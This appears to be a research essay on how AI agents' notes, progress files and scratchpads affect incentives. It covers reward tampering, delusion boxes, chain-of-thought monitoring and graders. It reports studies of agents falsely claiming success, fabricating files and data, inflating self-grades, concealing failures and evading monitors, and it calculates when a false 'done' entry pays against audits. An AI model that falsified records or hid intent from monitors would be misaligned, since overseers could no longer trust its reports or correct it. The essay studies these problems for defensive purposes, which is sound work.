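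The closest informal case comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It enabled a one-million-token context for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but capped use at 200,000 tokens. According to Cognition, the model then behaved as if it had plenty of room and stopped taking shortcuts. This suggests that a model's expectations about its future context can change its current behaviour. But Cognition was describing a useful trick, not a controlled comparison, and the change was in shortcut-taking rather than note-writing.

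Roman Leventov, responding on LessWrong to Kenton and colleagues, denies that their method is a valid way to discover agents from empirical data. The method does require someone to choose the variables first, and its proof of correctness assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. Language models often don't, so an agent that keeps writing unread notes may have no purpose for them or may have planned badly.

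### What causal state binding measures

Some experiments test a different arrow by changing an agent's memory and observing its next action. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, asks whether actions follow the information that ought to decide them, such as a memory, a reason or a veto. The model outputs one of six action codes. The experimenter fixes the correct answer in advance, hides it from the model, and then changes either the decisive information or something irrelevant. If an agent's actions are properly bound to its state, only changes to the decisive information should affect them.

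The main benchmark has 57,816 scored outputs from seven collections of prompts. In a separate test of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, completely removing the decisive field reduced accuracy from 0.998 to 0.037. A milder removal, tried on four models, reduced accuracy by only 0.041 on average, so the result depends heavily on how thorough the removal is. When Jia supplied a decisive field from another case, gpt-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and qwen3-max 53.3%.

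These results are good evidence that stored text can control a later action, which is the arrow M → D2. They provide little evidence about the arrow's strength in ordinary work, because the decisive field in some of these tests nearly spelled out the action code. They also do not show whether an agent would write differently if its notes had different effects. The experimenter edits the memory text in the prompt after any decision about what to write, so the writer's policy cannot adapt.

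Jia also tested the measure on 300 real software issues, where six models had to find the file that needed changing. Adding the binding score to other predictors of success raised their accuracy from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score may be useful outside artificial choices, though finding a file is very different from managing a memory. Jia limits the claims to the protocols tested, and the paper is a single-author preprint.

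One of Jia's additions was a small program that checked whether the decisive field belonged to the current case and overrode the model's action if it did not. This reduced the share of cases in which the system followed the wrong field to 3.3% for both models, without changing their weights or original outputs. Someone who draws the boundary at the weights can still represent this, but must put a separate node for the check between the model's output and the final action.

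### A procedure for drawing writes

A write often has the same value under all three views, so a diagram mainly needs to record who can change each store of text and what that text can affect. The following steps combine the results above and are not a published method.

1. List each store, and give it a new node whenever its contents can change.
2. List its writers, including people and programs, with an arrow from each. Show what each writer knew at the time. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), for example, the agent decides how to summarise and group information, while the surrounding program preserves the source evidence.
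3. List its readers. Draw an information link to every decision whose context may include the text, and an ordinary causal arrow to anything that executes it.
4. Ask whether the evaluator reads it, meaning whoever or whatever assigns the score. If so, draw a path from the store to utility that goes through the evaluator's judgement. Since this path avoids the agent's later decisions, the informativeness result no longer applies.
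5. Ask whether it carries objectives. If later sessions would adopt them, give each session its own utility.

The table applies these steps to four typical cases. The entries will vary with the deployment.

| Store | Writers | Readers | Does the evaluator read it? | Does it carry objectives? | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | The model during the task | Later calls in the same task | Sometimes, in training or monitoring | Rarely, beyond restating the task | A chance node between calls |
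| Notes file | Each session, and anyone with access to storage | Later sessions, possibly with another user or model | Only if someone inspects or grades it | Usually not, but it can | A chance node with a link to every session that may load it |
| Self-edited instruction file | People and the agent | Every session in the project, teammates and other agents | Often, if changes need review | Often | Separate nodes for facts, methods and objectives, with separate utilities if sessions adopt different goals |
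| Self-rewritten scaffold | Developers and the agent | The computer that executes it | Possibly, and it may contain the scoring code | It can, by choosing the goals that each session receives | A variable with arrows to every context, action or score it can alter |

One file may need more than one row. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent keeps a file of notes on past events, under a header with an instruction to add new notes at the end and never rewrite old ones. If the agent can edit both the notes and the header, they need separate nodes. Changing a note affects what the agent knows about one event in a later session, while changing the header can affect every note it writes afterwards.

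## When an agent gains by falsifying what it will later observe

The informativeness result implies that a coding agent gains nothing by writing "all tests pass" after a failed run if the only reader is its own next session. The agent may gain if a script counts the entry towards its score. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines an extreme version of this second case, in which agents can set everything they observe.

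### The delusion box

In their thought experiment, a delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, a program d_t for the box and an ordinary act in the world. If the world produces observation o_t^e, the agent receives

o_t = d_t(o_t^e).

At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. The agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power, and they have explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what gives them utility.

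| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations by the shortest route |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
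| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

Let P be the probability the reward-seeker assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and goes unused. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would always get the full reward of 1 in a world without the box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5.

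The goal-seeker will use the box on weaker evidence. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so if the goal takes ten steps in the world and three with the box, it uses the box when P × 2⁻³ exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, which means when P is above 1/128. The prediction-seeker can become convinced that a box exists long before it has learned how a complicated world works, and it can then use the box to make its own observations predictable. The knowledge-seeker has no such use for the box, because the box can only return what the agent's own program put there and so teaches it nothing about the world.

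Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't claim to prove each one fully. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard objects that such an agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas people will want agents for many purposes. A coding agent that sought only knowledge would have no reason to fix a bug it already understood.

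Ring and Orseau then place the agent's code in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They compare the reward-seeker with a survival agent, which earns 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, the only other program the agent can become is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. An ideal reward-seeker then earns 1 while its code is intact and 0 once the simpleton replaces it. It therefore has the same utility as the survival agent, so the two behave alike.

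The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a conflict between using the box and protecting their code, because the box replaces the information they would need to notice threats to that code. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but surviving is not enough to achieve its goal. Aiming to survive can also make an agent timid. If an action once deleted a survival agent's code for a single step, the agent may eventually stop trying that action and so never find out whether it has become harmless.

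The nearest equivalent among language-model agents would be one that can write its own score and edit its scaffold. If it maximised that score, it would no longer need to do its task, but it would have a reason to stop a developer from replacing the scoring script.

### The same problem as a diagram

In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues represent the box by a variable Θ^O, the observation function, which determines how the state of the world appears in the observation O. The incentive to tamper runs along the path

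A_1 → Θ_2^O → O_2 → R_2.

The reward function stays as its designer wrote it, but its input is false. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, the agent earns reward for diamonds that it can see in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and it scores highest by covering its whole view with them and then walking to the goal. They count a change in Θ^O as tampering only if it goes beyond the range that the designer intended, since an agent that turns its head also changes how the world appears.

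This also applies to memory. If a test program writes the log, the agent can falsify it only by interfering with the program or its settings, which correspond to Θ^O. If the agent writes the entry itself, it chooses the observation directly, so the path shortens to A → O → R.

An agent can gain from false entries in its own records when an evaluator relies on them. For example, a dashboard might count the items marked "done" in the agent's progress file, a reviewer might approve a change because the agent's own test log looks clean, or a developer might train the model on the episodes it graded highest in its stored self-assessments. Without such an evaluator, false entries only do harm. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes work by Asadolahi and colleagues in which self-assigned rewards were too high for wrong episodes in a memory bank, and agents then reused those episodes.

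The reward for a false claim depends on the evaluator. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites two cases from other research. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates an agent's environment learned to insert assurances of success into the tool outputs it predicted. Its scores from a judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. In the other case, a GPT-4 judge preferred persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task in less than 1% of comparisons.

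### How likely an audit has to be

Suppose a task has failed and the agent must write an entry about it. An honest entry scores 0. A false "done" scores 1, or −1 if an audit catches it, which happens with probability q. The false entry is then worth

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

on average, so falsifying pays if q is below 0.5.

If the false entry also misleads the next session and the agent loses 0.4 as a result, the entry is worth 0.6 − 2q to the agent, which gains only if q is below 0.3. This assumes the agent loses the 0.4 even when the audit catches the entry. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions.

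| Arrangement | Average value of a false "done" | Pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evaluator uses the entry | 1 − 2q | 0.5 |
| The next session is misled too | 0.6 − 2q | 0.3 |
| The same, but auditors correct a false entry before the next session reads it | 0.6 − 1.6q | 0.375 |
| The same as the second row, but a caught entry scores −4 | 0.6 − 5q | 0.12 |
| The agent leaves the truth for the next session in a separate file | 1 − 2q | 0.5 |

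Correcting the entries an audit catches protects the next session, but it also removes part of the agent's own reason to be honest. The developer would need slightly more effective audits to deter the same agent.

The 0.4 deters the agent only if the writer cares how the next session does. On the several-agents view, a writer scored only on its own session may not care, and its threshold would then go back up to 0.5.

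The last row illustrates a remark by Everitt and colleagues. When the agent and the reward function share an observation, the agent has some reason to leave it accurate, because it may need the information itself. The agent loses that reason if they use different observations. Giving an agent a private notebook alongside its official progress file may therefore make the official file less reliable. A private code within a single file, like the reversed words in the repair example, may have the same effect.

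In practice, q depends on how often someone checks and how well they spot a false entry. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well readers spot changes to records of coding agents' runs. They made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

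If the first model checked every entry in the example and did equally well, q would be 0.49. That is high enough to deter an agent that shares the harm of misleading the next session, but slightly too low to deter one that doesn't. The comparison is rough because Dai and colleagues chose alterations that were hard to notice, and an auditor could rerun the tests instead of only reading the record.

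### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies for observation tampering. The simpler one is a history-based reward, which depends on all actions and observations so far, not just the latest observation. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the problem by rewarding the agent only while its actions match that policy. In the grid world, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops, and it would stop rewarding one that went to fetch a fake diamond.

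As Everitt and colleagues point out, a designer who knew the right policy could simply program it. A more useful reward function would reward many acceptable histories. For a coding agent, it might reward a report of "done" only if the history contains a test run after the last edit, with output showing that every test passed, so a false claim without that evidence would earn no reward.

This works only if the history is genuine. If the reward function reads the history from a file that the agent can edit, the history H is another observation, and the path A → H → R restores the incentive. The agent could insert a test run that never happened. Checking the recorded actions against the approved policy might not reveal the fake run, just as a similar check missed some of the fake histories in Orseau and Ring's work on memory.

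It therefore matters who writes the record. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the scaffold program wrote the record. Sealing the record gives limited protection. They added a hash chain, a series of codes that reveals any later change to an entry, to one program and then made it write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it invented a sentence. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the program wrote them.

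They had far more success with a second record of the messages between the scaffold program and the model, kept outside the program. On a set of runs for which they had fixed every rule in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The second record also revealed accidental gaps. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records because it discards replies it rejects.

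In the audit example, a history-based reward can therefore work if the agent can edit its notes but not the log of its actions. An agent that can rewrite its scaffold program may also be able to change that log, leaving only the outside record. Even an outside record can't show that a statement is true. If the model wrote "done", both records will contain the word, so the reward has to depend on the logged test output and not on what the agent wrote about it.

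*Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a file that keeps machine-recorded evidence apart from the previous agent's notes. The evidence section lists the changed files, the latest test command and the failed assertion. The notes follow under their own heading, so the next session can compare them with the evidence.

### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Hibbard proposed the other remedy, a belief-based reward. The agent uses its observations to estimate the state of the world, and its utility depends on that estimate instead of on the observations. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would not want to deceive himself about how they are.

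In his first worked example, an agent earns 1 whenever its choice matches a hidden bit and 0 otherwise. The bit follows a regular cycle, but each step has a 1% chance of a disturbance that changes the pattern. Two visible bits help the agent track the hidden one. The example's delusion box lets the agent overwrite both visible bits, but it would then miss the disturbances. If the agent assigns probability p to the hidden bit being 1, its highest expected reward is the larger of p and 1 − p, which increases as p moves from 1/2 toward 0 or 1. The agent doesn't overwrite its observations because doing so would leave it less certain of the hidden bit.

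Hibbard shows this for simple examples but does not prove it for agents in general. He also notes an exception for an environment with no randomness. Once the agent has learned exactly how such an environment works, it can predict everything without observing it, so it no longer places a higher value on accurate observations.

An agent that remembers faking an observation will not believe it. A language-model agent that keeps its beliefs in a notes file may lack this protection, because a later session does not remember writing the notes. Suppose that 30% of tasks succeed, and that the reward equals the next session's estimate of the probability that the task is done. With honest notes, the average reward is 0.3. If the agent always writes "done" and the next session knows this, the note is uninformative, so the estimate and the average reward are both still 0.3. But if the next session believes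 the note, the average reward rises to 1. Belief-based rewards therefore remove the incentive to falsify only if the later session correctly accounts for how its notes might have been falsified.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief-based reward depends on how the agent's predictive model represents its beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from the first model to the second and the reward function stays the same, the reward will favour the opposite behaviour.

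A TI-considering agent, which expects its later actions to follow the changed objective, may therefore want to preserve its predictive model. If Θ_2^PM is the model it will use at step 2 and B_3¹ is the belief state at step 3 according to the original model, the path is

A_1 → Θ_2^PM → A_2 → B_3¹ → R_3¹.

An agent could also protect its objective by changing the reward function to match the new model. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

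A similar problem could arise with a progress file. Suppose a script gives a point for every item marked "1", meaning finished, and a developer later changes "1" to mean blocked but forgets to update the script. Later sessions would then earn points for blocked work. A TI-considering agent would have a reason to resist the new convention, and in this case its resistance would be useful. It would have the same reason to resist a better predictive model if the reward function would misread that model's output.

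Even if a belief state is stable, the reward function must interpret it correctly, or the agent can look for states that the function scores wrongly. The beliefs must also contain information about progress, and they can't contain more than the agent's history supports. Scoring a notes file adds another difficulty, because what the agent writes there may differ from what it would predict if asked.

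### Telling false records from mistakes

A record can be false without any attempt to deceive. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent reported that its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. It had made the change, but the routine it called discarded every instruction because each began with a comment. The agent seems not to have known this until the user challenged it.

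Agents' memory files contain similar mistakes. *Is this machine playing?* describes an agent whose notes contained the belief that it should build towers by throwing blocks, because placing them was unreliable. When the experimenters erased this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), agents recorded suggestions that the user had never accepted, and between 86% and 100% of those that remained in memory appeared as confirmed facts. Neither result indicates that the agent stood to gain from the false entry.

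The benchmark *DecepEval* (2026) sets out criteria for deception in coding tasks. If an agent sees only passing tests and reports them accurately, a later failure in hidden tests is an ordinary error. Deception includes concealing a failed test or claiming to have made a check that the agent never made. Changing a test counts as deception only if the change weakens a required check and the final report conceals or misrepresents the change.

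An agent's actions alone can wrongly suggest that it is hiding a failure. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks that it could not complete honestly because one test contradicted the others. The computer running the experiment logged every edit and reran the original tests. Of the 12 runs whose instructions did not forbid changing tests, nine looked like false claims of success from the log alone, but the agent had disclosed its edit in all nine. It hid no failures in 36 runs across three versions of the instructions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The agent could also submit "not done", an option that some progress files lack.

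### Experiments on false reports and invented files

Other experiments have found high rates of concealment. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. GPT-5 judged whether each agent disclosed the failure.

In some tasks, agents had to download a document and then answer a question about it or do other work. When they had no download tool, they failed to report the problem in 72% of cases on average, and in 22% they created a false version of the document on the computer. When the document did not exist online, they concealed the failure in 61% of cases and fabricated the file in 45%. A file did not count as fabricated if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often created synthetic files but labelled them as such, so its fabrication rates were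 only 5% and 0%.

Some agents then read the invented file and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. This resembles a delusion box, since the agent creates its own observation and then treats it as information about the world. In other tasks, the logs showed that the agent knew what was missing. One log recorded "Dose found: None" before the agent gave a definite dose, which is stronger evidence of deliberate concealment than a wrong answer alone.

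Guo and colleagues nevertheless suggest explanations that don't involve an aim to deceive. Training may favour answers that look complete, and agents may treat an error message as a minor problem to work around. Telling agents not to guess and to report problems reduced the rate of concealment from 64–83% to 25–50% for three models on the single-document tasks. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format also reduced it, which suggests that a progress form with no space for "could not check" may encourage false entries.

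Agents also misreport their work on tasks they are able to complete. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that covered every file.

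Smyth and colleagues compare each claim with the transcript and do not infer intent. The agent had the evidence in its context, but it may have lost track of which files it had opened. Yang and colleagues do not infer intent either. In their study of real coding sessions, 162 of 435 sampled work reports (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. These figures show how far a later session or an evaluator can trust a report, but they do not measure how often an agent lies.

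The timing of false claims gives some further evidence. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and began doing so once the failure had become unrecoverable. This is when the incentive in the audit example would appear, because the agent can no longer gain anything from an honest entry. But an agent that had simply learned to end every task with a success message might show the same pattern.

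To separate incentive from habit, an experimenter has to change the reward for a false entry. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) did this during training, with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models completed a task and then graded their own work on a scale from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of the work. When the grade is the reward and honest work can earn at most r < 1, a false top grade gains at least 1 − r each time. The theory therefore predicts inflated grades only in that condition.

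In the summarisation task, self-assigned grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Llama-3.1-8B learned to give itself about 0.95 while its measured quality was about 0.05. Its measured quality was about 0.20 when it trained on the outside measure and gave no grades. On sentiment classification, where answers are clearly right or wrong, grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.20 when they determined the reward, and the gap was near zero or negative when they did not.

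The gap of 0.55 shows that a model may overrate its work even when it gains nothing from it. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. But both conditions used the same measure, so the difference between them is good evidence that the reward increased the inflation. Africa and Ting caution that disconnecting the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which could still inflate their grades to influence whether people trust or deploy them.

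## Scratchpads and the other readers of what an agent writes

When Africa and Ting's models graded their own work, they wrote the grade for an evaluator. The first reader of a scratchpad, which researchers usually call a chain of thought, is the model itself. Other readers may include a user who follows the reasoning on screen, a monitor that looks for misbehaviour, or a grader that helps set the reward during training. One has to decide how to draw the scratchpad in a diagram before adding these readers.

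### One decision, several, or none

Suppose a model has to multiply two numbers, X. It writes some working, S, and then gives an answer, A.

The simplest diagram has one decision node with arrows to both S and A. This is enough for a developer who only wants to know what an agent's actions do to the world. It can also show the working reaching an outside reader, but not the working helping the answer, because a single decision fixes both.

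A diagram with a decision for every model call, or even every word, can show this. An early decision D1 produces S, and a later decision D2 reads S and produces A. But the numbers normally stay in the context, so D2 also has an information link from X. A causal influence diagram puts no limit on how hard a policy may be to compute, so an ideal D2 could multiply the numbers without the working. The working would then have no value to D2, just as the repair agent's note has none under perfect recall.

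Real models benefit from writing out their working because they can do only a limited amount of computation at each step. Representing this requires restricting D2 to rules that the model can carry out. If the model answers correctly 30% of the time without working and 90% of the time with it (invented figures), S is worth 0.6 per problem. An ideal reader would need S only for things that X doesn't determine, such as which of two equally good methods the model happened to start with.

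The third option is to treat the steps of the scratchpad as ordinary variables between X and A, part of the computation behind a single decision. This diagram can't express an incentive to write one step instead of another, because it contains no decision about what to write. It is useful for experiments on how the computation works. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses this approach for models whose intermediate steps are lists of numbers instead of text. Each step is a variable in a structural causal model, a set of equations where each variable is a function of its causes. The experimenter overwrites one step and measures the effect on the output.

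The same approach can separate the words of a step from the computation that produced them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes two idealised structures in which a step could have identical words. In the first, the computation behind the step affects the later reasoning and, through it, the answer. In the second, the computation still produces the words, but the answer depends mainly on what the model had before the step.

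If one computation produces both an agent's scratchpad and its answer, a reader can learn about the answer from the scratchpad even if the scratchpad doesn't influence the answer. An experimenter who edits the scratchpad and sees no change in the answer has shown that the scratchpad lacks influence, but it may still be informative enough for a monitor to use.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

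Since at least 2023, researchers have damaged a model's written reasoning to test whether the model's answer depends on it (Lanham et al., 2023). More recent studies try to identify which steps affect the answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how probable a model found each answer at the end of every reasoning step, across several families of reasoning models and a range of tasks. The models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged. Stopping the reasoning once the answer was stable shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. This is good evidence that the arrow from the later text to the answer is missing or very weak, but it does not show that the earlier text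 is dispensable.

A finer test changes one step at a time. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random offsets to the numbers in a step, cuts the reasoning off and prompts the model for its final result. The effect of the step is, in simplified notation,

P(original answer | step intact) − P(original answer | step altered).

The paper calls steps with a minimal effect "decorative". It measures the effect twice, once with the preceding steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. It needs the second measurement because reasoning repeats itself. Suppose a model works out that 17 × 6 = 102 and later writes "so we have 102". Altering the second line may change nothing, since the model can copy the number from the first. If the first line is also altered, the second may be the only source of the right number, and altering it could change the answer.

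Repetition between steps seems to be common. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), the researchers deleted or altered single steps and left the rest of the chain in place. In the vast majority of cases this had no meaningful effect, and they concluded that the model could recover the answer from other steps. The whole scratchpad may therefore have a strong effect even when no single step does. Jia's tests of stored text showed a similar contrast between complete and milder removal.

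Another problem with edits is that the model may write the deleted idea again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues (2025) address this by having the model regenerate everything after a given point many times. They measure a sentence's resilience, which is the number of attempts it takes to remove its content, and its effect on the output once that content is completely gone. Important planning statements were hard to remove but had large effects when they were gone. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect in test scenarios where an agent may resort to blackmail. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to take the self-preservation sentence in such a transcript as the motive, though a person reading it might well do so.

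Macar and colleagues also studied hints that changed a model's output even though the model never mentioned them. The hints influenced the reasoning slightly at many points, and the influence persisted after the experimenters removed them. In the diagram, this is a path from the hint through S to the answer, so the arrow from S to D2 can carry information that a human reader would miss.

An experimenter can also change which model writes the text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes a test in which a different model writes the next reasoning step, in the first person, before the original model continues. The original model's rule for reading the text stays the same.

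### A diagram with an extra reader

In the diagram with two decisions and no outside reader, the working can affect utility only along

S → D2 → A → U.

Every path from S to utility passes through D2. Everitt and colleagues' informativeness result therefore implies that, if D2 uses the text well, the agent's only reason to influence S is to make it more informative.

Now add a grader, G, which reads the working and contributes to the reward. The diagram gains the path

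S → G → U.

This path avoids D2, so the informativeness result no longer applies. The agent may now have an incentive to write whatever G scores highly, whether or not it helps with the answer. (Everitt and colleagues do not discuss scratchpads. This is an application of their result.)

To see how large the extra reward must be, suppose the model can write rough working or polished prose. Rough working leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, but the grader gives it 0.2 for style. Polished prose leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and scores 1 for style. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus w times the style score.

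| Weight w | Rough working: 0.9 + 0.2w | Polished prose: 0.8 + w | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra arrow) | 0.90 | 0.80 | Rough working |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Rough working |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.30 | Polished prose |

Polished prose is the better choice once the weight w is above 0.125. The threshold is above zero only because polishing makes the answer worse. Text after Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundary no longer affects the answer, so any weight above zero would be enough to favor polishing it.

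The same structure causes a problem if the grader penalises working that reveals an intention to cheat. The agent can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating and leaving the intention out of its working. If the grader has no evidence besides the working, it rewards both equally.

### Which readers create such a path

A reader creates this path only if its response affects what the diagram counts as utility. Many scratchpad readers meet that condition only sometimes or not at all.

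Users often see only a processed version of an agent's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, they normally get answers, summaries of the reasoning and the agent's interactions with tools, but not the exact reasoning. The path then runs from S through the summary to the user, and continues to the reward only if the user's reaction affects it, for example because a developer trains on ratings. Text that a user can't see may also serve the agent at the user's expense. Hürriyet Daily News, in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. OpenAI found that models often followed instructions to hide mistakes, but cautioned that its reports covered individual cases and didn't show how common such behaviour was.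 The instructions to invent data affected the outcome through the model's own later decisions. If the user had been able to read them, the user's objection would have been a second path, working against the first.

Monitors now often read what agents write. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has good reason to show monitors the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI researchers, found that monitors with this access outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

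A monitor that can stop a task adds a path from what the agent writes to the reward for that task, because the agent can't complete a stopped task. A monitor that only sends reports to engineers adds no such path within the current task, but it can add a slower one if the engineers adjust the graders to penalise what the reports describe. The text from one training run then affects the reward in the next, even though no grader reads it.

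An extra reader can influence what a model learns to write even if the model never thinks about that reader, because training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Some models do reason about such readers. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task, and reports an increase in it across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Its researchers do not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but they warn that models may stop expressing it in the chain of thought.

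### Removing the grader's arrow

A developer can keep the link from the scratchpad to the monitor and remove the link to the grader. OpenAI includes this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its September 2026 guidelines on the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under one guideline, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it.

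In the diagram this deletes S → G. The grader still reads the answer, so the working can affect the reward only along

S → D2 → A → G → U,

which passes through the agent's own later decision. The informativeness result applies again. The monitor can go on reading S, provided that its findings do not return to the reward by another route.

OpenAI has not always kept to this arrangement. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses some training of recent OpenAI models in which graders could see the reasoning. The reviewer examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with its analysis. This fits the diagram, since a grader might see the reasoning and still base its score almost entirely on the answer. It would be risky to conclude from one accident that the arrow is harmless.

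### Can training on answers alone shape the scratchpad?

Hiding the scratchpad from graders doesn't isolate it from training. The scratchpad still affects the reward through the answer, so training favours any text that leads to a high-scoring answer. This path doesn't reward text for being legible to people. If a terse private shorthand helps D2 as much as plain sentences do, both earn the same reward.

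The working and the answer also come from the same weights. In a mechanised graph, the weights would be a common cause of the rules behind D1 and D2, and training on answers changes the weights. If a grader marks down answers that admit uncertainty, the model may learn to leave uncertainty out of its working as well, even though no grader has seen it. The path rule does not cover this effect because it concerns what an agent gains from a choice, not how training on one kind of text affects another.

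The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed, and most of it comes from OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, described the ability to monitor reasoning as fragile. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models had little ability to control their reasoning text. That ability increased with model size but decreased with further training after the initial phase. If training on answers steadily taught models to manage their scratchpads, one would expect further training to increase it.

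By November, OpenAI's results were less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. It also found that models could do more without written reasoning when their base model predicted text better, and also after some architecture changes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

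Of the two measures, control over the text concerns how freely D1 can choose S, and ability without written reasoning concerns the direct link from X to D2. The stronger that link is, the less D2 depends on the written reasoning in S, and the less accuracy the model loses by changing S. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model could have a great deal of control and no reason to use it, so neither measure shows that training on answers created an incentive to mislead a reader.

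The March and November findings could both be right, since the effect of training may depend on the tasks, the data and the model. But given the November finding, the March result can't support a general claim that more training makes reasoning harder to control.

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This drop is hard to attribute to training on answers, because the models differ in other ways. Astra, for example, uses looped Transformers. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers worry about this architecture, mainly because other companies might copy and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. That worry applies whether or not the architecture made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If it came true, the scratchpad would no longer be text, and hiding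 it from graders would preserve nothing a human monitor could use.

A proper test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same rewards for answers, and vary only whether the grader's score also depends on the reasoning. Comparing the copy graded only on answers with the model before training would show how much rewarding answers alone changed the scratchpad, and comparing the copies with each other would show the effect of adding an arrow from reasoning to score. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, access to training checkpoints and records for a four-month outside assessment, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is to examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be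 detectable.

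## Whether agents anticipate how later sessions will use what they write

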